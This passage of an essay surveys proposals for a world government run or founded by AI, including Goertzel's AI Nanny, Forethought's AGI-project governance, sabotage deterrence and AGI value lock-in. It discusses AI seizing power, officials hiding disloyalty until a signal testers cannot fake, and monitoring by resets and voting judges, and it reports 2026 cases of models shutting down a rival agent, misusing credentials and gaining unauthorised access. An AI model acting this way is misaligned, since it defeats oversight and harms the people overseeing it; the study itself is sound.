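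Goertzel thought the first four likely but not certain. The fifth is a value judgement, and it explains the time limit. He admitted 200 years was arbitrary. If people had not solved the problem by then, they could relaunch the Nanny for another couple of centuries. If they solved it after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, which he thought tolerable because life under the Nanny would be pleasant.

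When critics told him that setting up the Nanny would require a world government, he replied, "yes it would … sort of". Either one party would install the machine without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would cooperate more closely than they do today. He thought both were conceivable, and expected cooperation to become much easier once leaders saw how serious the dangers were.

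This concession matters a great deal for the third premise because the hardest political step would come before the Nanny was switched on. A party that could install the Nanny against the wishes of nuclear-armed states would already be able to dominate them, and governments that agreed to install it would already have agreed to give up final authority. The Nanny might govern well afterwards, but it could not help anyone reach that point.

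The builders would be in danger too. Other people might suspect them of adding a secret override, and Goertzel thought some would probably capture and torture them for the password. He suggested an open, international and democratic project to make this less likely, but such a project again requires a good deal of cooperation before the machine exists.

### Why anyone would want a guardian

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* supports Goertzel's second and third premises. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Every ball drawn so far has been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with simple materials such as metal, glass and a source of electricity.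 Nobody knew in advance that this was impossible.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless three present conditions change sufficiently. States cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would use a terrible weapon even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom did not claim to know that a technology capable of causing such devastation under these conditions is possible, but he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is not.

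Ordinary policing might not be enough if destroying a city became easy. Suppose one person in a million would do it. In a world of 8 billion people, that makes 8,000 potential attackers, and a police force that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight.

Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, argues that states will not be able to protect people from small groups that use new technologies to attack. Some scholars had proposed that governments become a little "less liberal" and watch their citizens much more closely. Torres replies that the same technologies also weaken the state's ability to enforce its laws, so governments would be less able to use the extra surveillance powers. The only plausible escape Torres can see at present is a "supersingleton", run by a friendly superintelligence and founded on a new social contract. On this view, the need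 for protection from other people is a further reason to work on controlling superintelligence.

The premise could be wrong, because the same advances might help defenders more than attackers, for example by producing vaccines within days of an outbreak. And if the danger comes from small groups, each state could police its own territory under a common treaty, without a higher authority. Bostrom separates very effective policing from global governance for this reason. Global governance matters more when the danger comes from states themselves, such as when a new weapon gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. But a policing treaty would fail if even one state refused to police its laboratories or lost control of them, so the case for a world authority becomes stronger as weapons become easier to make.

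### Whether a safe guardian would be easier to build

Goertzel's fourth premise has drawn the most direct technical objection. According to the Alignment Forum's summary of the debate, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly superintelligence.

One of the Nanny's goals is to avoid actions that most people would oppose if they knew about them. To do this, the machine would have to predict the informed opinions of billions of people. Yudkowsky's proposal that a machine act on what humanity would want if it knew more requires a very similar prediction. A small mistake in defining "knew" or "oppose" would affect the whole world, and people could not easily correct it, because the machine would resist changes to its goals.

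Goertzel had replied only to a stronger claim, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AI that stayed friendly, which he found wholly implausible. He thought the really hard problem was keeping a machine's goals intact while it redesigned itself into something far more intelligent, which the Nanny would not do. This is a reasonable point about goals that change, but Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection still stands, because the Nanny's goals could be wrong from the start. Goertzel agreed that nobody could specify them perfectly and wanted people to test the machine before giving it much power. He wrote only "Oops" in reply to his own scenario in which someone notices a fatal flaw just after the launch, when it is too late to undo.

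In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin agrees that a superintelligent guardian would bring back all the usual problems of control. He instead proposes a worldwide police system that runs on narrow AI, meaning AI that is very good at particular tasks but has no general intelligence. A nuclear superpower's intelligence service would first use such systems to gain an overwhelming advantage, for instance by finding an enemy's nuclear weapons and the codes that disable them. It could then make the enemy accept inspections, perhaps without a war, and watch for anyone building a dangerous AI. He thinks this is most likely to start in the US National Security Agency or the Chinese government.

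Turchin's machine might be easier to control, but the people controlling it would be spies. He lists corruption and a "mafia-state" among the risks and calls the plan dangerous but realistic.

The advantage might also be too brief or uncertain to use. Turchin expects it to last perhaps a year at most, and a government might not know it had the advantage. The United States had nuclear superiority in the 1940s, but in 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that the bomb was no longer a secret, which left the actual American advantage unclear. To be sure of its advantage, a government would have to know a great deal about its rivals' secrets. If neither side could be sure, both might hold back, and a tense balance between two AI systems could emerge instead of a single guardian.

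### A machine that founds the government itself

In these plans, people decide to put a machine in charge, but Straus (2025), in *AI will create a World Government*, expects the machine to make that decision itself. He thinks an AGI could probably improve itself fast enough to establish a world government, and that it would probably choose to do so to make the world more stable and to secure its own position. In his view, the first AGI would stay ahead of any others and could stop them from emerging.

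Straus supports world federation and has watched the postwar movement for it stall. Some democracies wrote the movement's aim into their constitutions, but the idea of using a world government to control dangerous technology has faded from discussion since the 1960s. Meanwhile the dangers have multiplied. His examples include self-replicating nanomachines and "mirror life", organisms that scientists would build from mirror images of the molecules in living things. He calls AI a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate attempt with poor odds that is still worth making because everything else has failed.

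Straus also thinks a world government could rule lightly. Older empires often had to make war on whole provinces to enforce their laws, whereas modern governments mostly punish individual offenders. An AGI could go further and stop a single dangerous person or experiment while leaving everyone else alone. Straus accepts that the same powers could produce a worse tyranny than any before.

Straus's argument depends on both the machine's ability and its motives, but he says less about the motives. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power because these are useful for almost any goal. Goertzel replied that this applies mainly to a system competing with others about as strong as itself. Straus's AGI might be in that position early on, before it had stopped its rivals. But an AI that seeks power for its own security might not want to govern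 people, and might find it simpler to get rid of them. Straus also expects an AGI to rewrite whatever goals its makers give it, so he advises people to prepare arguments that it might find persuasive. If he is right, nobody could rely on Goertzel's list of fixed goals.

He reasons that AGI is certain to arrive if it is possible, because anything possible will happen given enough time. That principle does not show that AGI will come soon or that the first one will have no equals.

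### When the first AGI project becomes the government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the people who run an AGI project could become a world government without any machine seizing power. The paper assumes they can align their AGI.

1. Someone has to decide what the AGI's instructions will be and who may change them. The obvious choice is the project's governing board.
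2. The board therefore controls the AGI, along with any later systems that the AGI helps to build.
3. If there is a large enough intelligence explosion, the AGI soon leads to superintelligence.
4. Unless other countries quickly intervene, the project then has a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other powers large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world.

Such a project might automate almost the entire economy, build an army very quickly, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence. Forethought calls this speculative. The project itself would choose whether to give up this power, for example by publishing the model or by giving political leaders its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

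How likely this is depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how concentrated it is. Suppose a project is six months ahead of its closest rival and both improve at the same rate. If their systems' capability doubles every year, the leader's are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. Capability is not a single quantity, but the example shows how a faster pace can make a six-month lead far more valuable. If the leader's progress then stopped, the rival would catch up in six months, so the fast pace also has to last long enough for the leader to use its advantage. Concentration matters because a leader that depended on foreign suppliers for its chips could be slowed down by them. Forethought says nobody yet knows how fast, sustained or concentrated an explosion would be.

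Whether an AI project could end up ruling the world also depends on who runs it. A private company is the least likely to do so, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. A national project has no government above it, but foreign governments might threaten war or refuse to supply parts for making chips until the leading country gave them the AI's weights. A group of governments could resist that pressure better, since it would be stronger, would leave fewer likely enemies outside it and might contain the whole chip supply chain.

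Even a country or project that could rule the world might choose not to. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to govern everyone, although Russell hoped that one power would. Its monopoly was much weaker than the advantage Forethought describes, since it had few bombs at first and a war would have been terrible for Europe. A project that could disarm its rivals with almost no harm would be more tempted. It would also have a strong reason to act, because someone else might otherwise build a superintelligence and gain power over it.

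### How Forethought would set up the project

If the first project became a world government, its internal rules could become the world's constitution. Forethought makes several tentative suggestions with this possibility in mind, leaving aside other reasons for or against an international project.

Forethought wants governments rather than a company to lead the project to build AGI. A company's AGI might answer only to the chief executive, who could become a dictator, and at best the largest shareholders would hold power. Forethought also wants several governments to take part, so that if one became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

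More controversially, the project would include only democracies. Forethought doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy, and fears that pushing for one could lead the Americans to proceed alone. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of rule by a strongman or the army, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

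Another of its arguments relies on measuring moral diversity in powers of ten. Going from a single ruler to a coalition that represents a hundred million people makes the number of people represented a hundred million times larger, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion makes it only about ten times larger. The second step looks small on this scale, but it would bring in most of humanity, who would otherwise live under laws they had no part in making.

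Votes within the coalition would have fixed weights. Forethought rejects one vote per country because each person in about a hundred small countries would have at least a hundred times the voting power of an American. If each person had one vote, a country might take over the government after AGI by increasing its population very quickly, either by creating digital citizens or by using artificial wombs and having robots raise the children.

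Suppose country A has 300 million people and country B has 100 million. If votes follow population, A has 75 per cent. If B then creates 800 million new citizens, it has 900 million people and A's share falls to 25 per cent. Fixing the shares at 75 and 25 per cent prevents this, but after B's growth each person in A has nine times as much voting power as each person in B. Fixed shares would protect the founders from a seizure of power but could become less fair every year, a tension Forethought recognises.

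Partly for this reason, it proposes that the founders agree in advance to treat the arrangement as temporary and renegotiate it after a set number of years. People could then design the permanent government with help from AGI and superintelligence. The precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under interim rules in 1964 and adopted permanent ones in 1973.

The comparison with Intelsat is only partly encouraging. No member of Intelsat could have used its satellites to conquer the others if the talks had failed. In an AGI project, whoever was in control when the term ended might prefer to keep things as they were. A fixed end date would help only if no member could run the machines alone, or if the machines would stop obeying a government whose term had expired.

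### Federation by consent

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that states would eventually form a world state even without superintelligent machines. By a world state he meant a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. National governments and cultures could survive under it, much as regional ones do in a federal country.

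Wendt saw two forces at work. People and groups want others to recognise them as equals, and will fight if they do not get this recognition. And because states without a common ruler compete in weapons, war becomes more and more destructive, which makes it costlier to leave anyone resentful. He described five stages, each of which breaks down because of something it leaves unsolved:

1. **A system of states.** No state accepts another's right to exist, so any of them may be conquered.
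2. **A society of states.** States recognise each other's sovereignty, but still fight limited wars.
3. **World society.** States settle their disputes peacefully and recognise individuals abroad as well, but nobody protects them from a state that goes back to violence.
4. **Collective security.** All the members defend any that is attacked, but they can still withdraw.
5. **The world state.** A common authority enforces the peace, and members can no longer leave.

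He guessed that this would take one or two centuries. Individual leaders could speed it up or delay it, and there could be setbacks, but he thought only the last stage was stable. The political scientist Vaughn Shannon objected in 2005 that his account left too little room for people to choose otherwise.

If states have a small but constant chance each year of forming a world state that never breaks up, they will almost certainly form one eventually, provided nothing prevents it first. Suppose the chance is 1 per cent a year. The probability that a world state exists is then about 63 per cent after a century and over 99 per cent after five centuries. But if there is also a 1 per cent chance each year of a war that ends civilisation, the chance of ever getting a world state is only about a half. The argument that a world state is inevitable also fails if a world state can break up, or if nuclear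 deterrence can keep the peace indefinitely.

AI could push states to consent to a world government in several ways. New weapons would make it more dangerous to remain without a common authority. Machines that verify and enforce treaties could keep members from taking back their promises, which is the difference between Wendt's last stage and the one before it. Governments might also trust a machine to apply federal law more evenly than a rival country's officials would.

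But AI also gives the strongest states the option of seeking dominance instead of joining a world government. Wendt's argument depends on powerful states losing more than they gain by denying others equal standing. A government that expected a decisive strategic advantage could deny others that standing with little harm to itself, and might see no reason to share power. Even a government that was unsure of winning might put off joining a federation until it knew how the race would turn out. States are most likely to consent to a federation while several of them think they could lose the race.

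### Attack before the founding

Rivals might act before a world government forms. Forethought warns that the prospect of being ruled could lead outsiders to steal the AI project's model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the project's facilities.

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would have good reason to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, because the rival's superintelligence would threaten its survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference with model training, then escalate to open cyberattacks on power stations and finally to missile strikes on data centres. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They hoped that if every government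 expected sabotage, none would try to dominate the others. To keep the standoff stable, they suggested that governments make clear how they would escalate, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

If rivals could reliably sabotage any project that threatened to dominate them, no single project could become the world's government. States would have to include their rivals in their projects, slow down together or accept the standoff. But this deterrence requires rivals to notice a dangerous project in time, reach it and agree on how much progress is too much. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but an AI project might pull ahead because of a new algorithm that its rivals knew nothing about. Bombing a building would also achieve little if copies of the weights existed elsewhere.

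Forethought proposes giving outsiders large benefits from AGI and believable assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty later. Suppose B, a country outside the project, values its present position at 40. It could attempt sabotage, which would lower its payoff by 5 and stop the project half the time. If the sabotage failed, the project would retaliate and leave B with nothing. Sabotage is therefore worth 0.5 × 40 − 5 = 15 to B.

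Suppose the project promises to leave B's position as it is. B will hold back only if it thinks the chance that the project will keep its word is above 37.5 per cent, because 0.375 × 40 = 15. If the project also offers benefits that raise the value of peace to 60, this threshold falls to 25 per cent. If AGI makes everyone so rich that peace would be worth 400, it falls to about 4 per cent.

Great wealth can therefore make up for a lot of distrust, as long as B wants wealth. If B mainly wants to govern itself or preserve its system of government, as many governments probably do, extra riches will hardly raise the 40, and B's decision will depend almost entirely on trust. Trust is also hardest to create in this case, because the promise concerns what the project will do once nobody can stop it. B is like the declining state in Fearon's account, which fears the peace it will have to accept later.

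The project could make its promise more believable by leaving outsiders with some power. It could give them a copy of the weights, let them keep control of parts the project needs, or build systems that refuse to violate their borders. But each of these would weaken the advantage that was supposed to make a world government possible. Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal say in the project. A coalition of democracies would leave out China and Russia, which have nuclear weapons, so some of the countries best able to attack the project would have little say in it.

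### Decisions that come before the machine

Even if a trustworthy superintelligence could design a good world government, people might have to make the most dangerous decisions before such a superintelligence existed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems that very fast progress would bring, but that others will arrive before it does. They could also come too fast for human institutions to handle, leaving no time for long debate or trial and error.

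All the routes are difficult because people would have to make important decisions before they had a superintelligent machine to advise them. They would have to choose the Nanny's goals. A project's board would have to write the AGI's instructions, and its members would have to agree on their shares of the vote. Governments would have to decide whether to bomb a rival's data centre while they still depended on human analysts and weaker machines.

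Waiting for superintelligence before negotiating would not always make agreement easier. While no one knows which country will build it first, every country has some reason to agree to share the results. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to do so. A superintelligence could then write an excellent agreement, but its owners might not want to sign it.

AI systems short of superintelligence could still help by drafting treaties or checking data centres. The founders of a world government could also leave many questions open. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making any new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, and generally trying to slow the intelligence explosion. Slower progress would leave more time for decisions and shrink the leader's advantage. But slowing down would require rival states to trust each other during the race,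 when they have the most reason not to.

### What governments were doing in late 2026

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had started to talk about these dangers, but neither was moving towards a common authority. In September they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, and to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese State Council confirmed an "AI Dialogue". President Donald Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the American name does not mean that the talks are only about machines far beyond human ability.

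On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also hoped the talks would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That could reduce the danger that one government attacks because it wrongly believes the other is about to pull ahead, but it would not reduce the danger of an attack when that belief is correct.

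Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Xi did call for AI to always remain under human control, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). If both leaders mean what they say, neither would let a machine guardian govern the world.

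Trump also rules out much weaker arrangements. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese organisations from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures.

Meanwhile the United States and China were each gathering partners. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, describes two groups. The US-led Pax Silica had 26 signatories and aimed to secure the AI supply chain. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, had grown from 29 members to 37.

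Pax Silica somewhat resembles the coalition Forethought has in mind, because it includes countries that supply chipmaking equipment, memory and minerals. But it is a non-binding declaration, and its members do not cover the whole supply chain. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent, so it could still put pressure on an American-led project. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and Singapore wants to work with the AI systems of both powers.

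## Whether a machine-run government could keep its purposes over time

The argument's fourth premise is that a world government, once founded, would keep its purposes. A government can stop pursuing its original purposes without losing power. For example, it might begin by keeping the peace and slowly turn to looking after its own officials, while still collecting every tax and commanding every army.

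The most detailed case that machines could prevent this comes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*. Lock-in means the fixing of some feature of the world so that it very probably persists for a very long time. They make three claims, all of which assume that AGI exists:

1. People will be able to store detailed descriptions of many different values far into the future without losing any information.
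2. With enough investment, people could build institutions run by AGI that would very probably pursue those values competently and faithfully, until something outside stopped them or the values themselves required them to stop.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

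According to "AGI and Lock-In", the AGI running such a government would have to be at least as cheap as human workers, but would not need to be superintelligent. The paper considers its arguments about storage and defence solid, and is less sure that AI systems would acquire the intended goals and keep them. It is most confident about a span of millions of years on Earth, because a government that gave up growth and new technology could last that long by changing very little. Lasting trillions of years would require space travel and might bring encounters with alien civilisations, but the paper still puts the chance that this is feasible at 20 per cent or more.

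### What brought earlier governments down

No government has lasted even 10,000 years, which seems to count heavily against the third claim. Finnveden and colleagues reply that four common causes of past failure might not affect a machine-run world government.

Some governments end through foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years when Germany lost the war, and Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Foreigners can also weaken a government by living better than its people do. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, because there would be no foreign countries.

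Governments also change when leaders age and die, because their successors may want different things. Caplan thought succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Death may have less effect on how long rulers stay in office, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would keep power only four years longer if nobody aged. AI officials would not age, and copies stored in many places would protect them against accidents and assassination.

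Technological and social change can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would end once people had invented every important technology. Finnveden and colleagues argue that even before then, no invention would be likely to enable a powerless faction to defeat a government that already dominated the world.

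The last cause is internal rebellion. A coup needs soldiers or police who join it or stand aside, and aligned AI officials would do neither. The success of a popular revolt without help from these officials would depend on how much force each side had.

All this makes past failures weaker evidence, but a new kind of government could also fail in new ways.

### How the government would store values and check its officials

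Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what the founders would have said about situations they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues propose that the founders also store minds that could be consulted. These could be digital copies of human brains, if that became possible, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. When a new dilemma arose, the government would start up the stored mind, explain the facts and ask for a ruling.

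Computers can preserve such a mind with error correction. In the simplest version, the government keeps several copies of the data and repairs any copy that differs from the majority. If it keeps those copies on different continents, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

Working AI officials are harder to preserve because they have to learn. The government could regularly reset an AI official that manages the world's grain reserves to an earlier version that had passed thorough tests. If the job needed years of accumulated knowledge, less experienced copies could supervise the official and block anything dangerous. Testers could also put it through simulated famines and coups, and check its internal computations for signs that it was trying to work out whether a famine was real.

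Testers cannot simulate some inputs. A disloyal AI official could wait for a signal that testers cannot produce but that it would recognise, such as the factors of an extremely large number. Finnveden and colleagues suggest extra supervision whenever an unprecedented input appears, and better tools for reading the official's computations.

For important decisions, several AI judges could vote. Suppose five judges each err in 1 per cent of cases, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only if at least three err together:

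10 × 0.01<sup>3</sup> × 0.99<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.01<sup>4</sup> × 0.99 + 0.01<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.00001

If five judges each err in 1 per cent of cases, independently of one another, the majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 decisions, a thousand times less often than a single judge. But if the judges always err in the same cases, the majority will be wrong 1 per cent of the time, as often as a single judge. Even if only a tenth of each judge's errors come from a shared flaw, all five will be wrong together about once in 1,000 decisions, and adding more judges with the same flaw would not reduce that rate.

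Copies of one AI system could easily share a flaw from their training, so Finnveden and colleagues recommend using votes among copies only to guard against drift that is effectively random. They also suggest giving the copies different summaries of the evidence, in different orders, which could reveal whether a copy's ruling depended on what it heard first.

### How small the yearly risk would have to be

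If a government has the same risk *q* of failing every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For an even chance of lasting a million years, *q* must be about 7 in 10 million.

| Yearly risk of failure | Period it has an even chance of surviving |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 years |
| 7 in 10 million | 1 million years |

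Suppose the government made one decision a year that would ruin it if the judges got it wrong. Five independent judges would give it an even chance of lasting about 70,000 years, but the partly shared flaw would cut that to about 700. These figures are not forecasts, since most mistakes would not be fatal, but they show that small flaws matter a great deal over such long periods.

### Why the claim is only that this is feasible

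Finnveden and colleagues focus mainly on what technology would allow, but whether anyone will build such a government also depends on what people want and whether they can agree. The authors acknowledge that almost nobody might build an institution whose goals they could not later change, and they consider reaching agreement between rival powers a larger obstacle than cost.

It also gives reasons why people might try. If AGI made wars and shifts of power come much faster, human leaders might need an unusually stable order to live out their natural lifetimes. They could start with arrangements designed to last a few decades and extend them later. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future might be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from people, though he is not confident that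 the events he describes will happen.

### A system that was never aligned

The machines might have the wrong goals from the start. A reset would only restore those goals, and supervisors built from the same system might share them.

Finnveden and colleagues reply that people who wanted a lasting institution would face an easier alignment problem than AI developers in general:

- AI systems of about human ability would be enough, so nobody would have to align a far superior mind.
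- The systems could be slow and expensive to check, because a dominant institution could ban unaligned competitors.
- The goals would only have to be close to the intended ones. A ban on weapons of mass destruction, for example, could succeed without handling every borderline case as its founders would have wished.

The reply about competitors applies only after the institution has become dominant. While states were still racing to build AGI, the founders would have rivals and little time. The reply about human-level systems also fits poorly with the wider case for world government, which relies on a superintelligence to find bargains that people cannot. Human-level AI officials might be easier to keep loyal but less able to reconcile everyone. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if alignment fails, misaligned AI systems would probably end up ruling the world. Such a government might be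 very stable, but no person would have chosen its purposes.

Developers' reports from 2026 describe fairly low risks from current models but do not show that anyone can verify the models' goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive "very unlikely" in the models it covers, but lists the possibility that they recognise tests more often than the company believes. In August Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, which also describes a test in which the model Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent. The evaluation organisation METR reviewed the report's misalignment section, but it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version, and the company could have vetoed publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of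 the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that nobody can test a model in every situation, and that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. OpenAI's audits found models that used other people's credentials and invented replacement records without telling the user.

Training machine officials on simulated crises is also risky, because an official trained on simulated coups could use a real army while believing it was still in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected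 them to the internet.

Anthropic's reassurance also rests partly on the view that its models probably lack strong abilities to act in secret and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. A machine with final authority over the world would be far more capable, and no higher authority could step in if it did harm.

### Learning that changes the goals

Value drift is a gradual change in the goals an institution or AI system acts on. Error correction keeps stored data intact, but a system's goals may change even when it processes correct data correctly. If an AI kept its goals in a separate file, it could learn without altering them. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AI's might be too.

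Suppose the founders tell their officials to protect every citizen's vote, and people later learn to copy their minds. The officials must then decide whether a copy is a citizen. Either answer could be reasonable, but later rulings will build on it. After several such decisions, the officials might be protecting something the founders would not recognise.

Finnveden and colleagues describe three warning signs. An official's aims may plainly contradict the original ones. An earlier version of the official, given a fair summary of the new aims, may be sure that those aims break a rule it never wanted broken. Or the official's conclusion may depend on something irrelevant, such as which argument it heard first. Supervisors could look for the first two signs by questioning the official and asking less informed versions of it to judge its reasoning. They could look for the third by giving several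 copies the same arguments in different orders.

Fair summaries are hard to write because a sensible decision can sound terrible to someone who lacks the facts behind it. If the earlier version objects too readily, the official cannot learn anything important, but if it rarely objects, it will miss real drift in the official's purposes.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that digital minds would keep stable values. He points out that firms, cities and nations can survive indefinitely but often change their values greatly. Software does not die either, but people keep changing it, and it decays. He also doubts that AGI would keep its values in a separate module.

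The safeguards in *AGI and Lock-in* partly answer Hanson, because they do not require a separate module and they include resetting officials to their state at the government's founding, which no city could do. But a reset official would know nothing that had happened since the founding. It would have to learn again before it could do its job, and that learning may change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, though they admit they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

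As a last resort, the government could keep its officials away from any argument that seemed to change their values, or stop research in philosophy altogether. This could preserve even values that would not hold up under close examination.

### Capture by those who can amend the goals

If some people can amend a government's goals, its purposes are only as stable as those people. Suppose the founders let any eight members of a twelve-person council pass an amendment, and they build AI officials that obey every valid amendment. Eight members then vote that from now on they alone will choose new members. The AI judges correctly confirm that the vote was valid, and the government updates the goals it resets its officials to, so its safeguards now protect the eight members' control.

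None of the machines has malfunctioned. In a human government, the eight would still need clerks, police and soldiers to cooperate, and some might refuse. Machine officials that always follow the amendment procedure would remove this obstacle.

Temporary control could become permanent. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the way a short period of entrenched power can turn into a longer one. In his example, the eight leaders of a one-world government have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing power each year during their first century, and use their position to halve that annual risk every century. Their chance of never losing power is about 82 per cent. If the annual risk stayed at 1 in 1,000, they would almost certainly lose power within ten thousand years.

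The founders could let the stored minds strike down amendments that defeated the government's original purpose. That would stop the eight, but it would give final power to the stored minds and to whoever trained them. *AGI and Lock-in* expects a government with complex goals to prefer a central interpreter, because officials who interpreted the goals separately might conflict. It accepts that this creates a single point of failure and suggests several interpreters who settle their disagreements before anyone acts. Conspirators would then have to corrupt more than one, though the same trick might fool them all if they were copies of one system.

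### Decay without competitors

A government might also keep its official goals while becoming worse at pursuing them. Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* compares world government to other complex systems that decay. As programmers add features to software, once-separate parts come to depend on each other, so each further change is harder. Reorganising the program helps for a while, but people eventually discard nearly all large programs and write new ones. Legal systems also become more tangled, although the emperor Justinian's reform of Roman law shows that rulers can sometimes simplify them. Older firms grow more slowly, industries with very few firms innovate less, and empires rise and fall. Hanson later added a 2023 study in which Scheffer and colleagues found that premodern states became more vulnerable with age.

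In most of these cases, renewal comes from replacement, as when new firms take customers from old ones or new programs replace those that nobody can repair. A world government would have no rival to replace it. The dialogue *A Brief Chat on World Government* suggests that an organisation without rivals gets worse until it is only just competent enough to survive, and might then fall when two crises arrive at once. If two unrelated kinds of crisis each strike in one year out of a hundred, they coincide about once in 10,000 years. That is rare by human standards, but over a hundred times too often for a government to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

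Hanson offers these comparisons as a reason for concern, and asks whether a world government could avoid decay by staying simple and modular. Machines might do better than human institutions. An AI that could trace how every law affected every other could simplify the legal code long before it became unmanageable, and an official that was reset could not grow complacent over decades. But the government could not reset its laws and records without losing what it had learned since writing them. Regions could try different policies and copy what worked, which would restore some competition if the central government was willing to learn from them.

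If nobody else can build a rival, a dominant government could also decay and govern badly for thousands of years without falling. Hanson fears a competent world government too, and in *Beware Competent World Govt* he calls one with bad values the most worrisome scenario.

### Stability and the ability to correct mistakes

The methods that prevent value drift can also prevent moral progress. Suppose founders in 1700 had stored their judges and used them to supervise every later official. When officials wanted to abolish slavery and let women vote, many of those judges would have reported serious drift and ordered a reset, as the founders had intended them to.

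*AGI and Lock-in* recognises this problem and suggests that a government might resist every kind of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill similarly describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people need to lock in some institutions and ideas, perhaps including free speech, to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to protect such a process by limiting competition could itself lock in the world's values.

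Allowing votes also leaves the government with some hard choices. Finnveden and colleagues imagine a government that wants to stay in power, obey its people and leave their beliefs alone. If some new technology leads the people to want a different government, it has to give up one of these aims. It could stay in power by ignoring what people want or manipulating their beliefs, or it could step down. Stepping down lets the people correct a mistake made at the founding, but it also lets them replace a good government with a worse one.

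## Resistance and rebellion

A world government could keep all its original purposes and still fall because people refused to live under it. The argument's fifth premise is that rebellion would not bring it down. One old objection is that a government that large would be too weak to hold together. Another is that it would have to be so strong that its members would fight to control it.

### Kant's anarchy and Waltz's civil war

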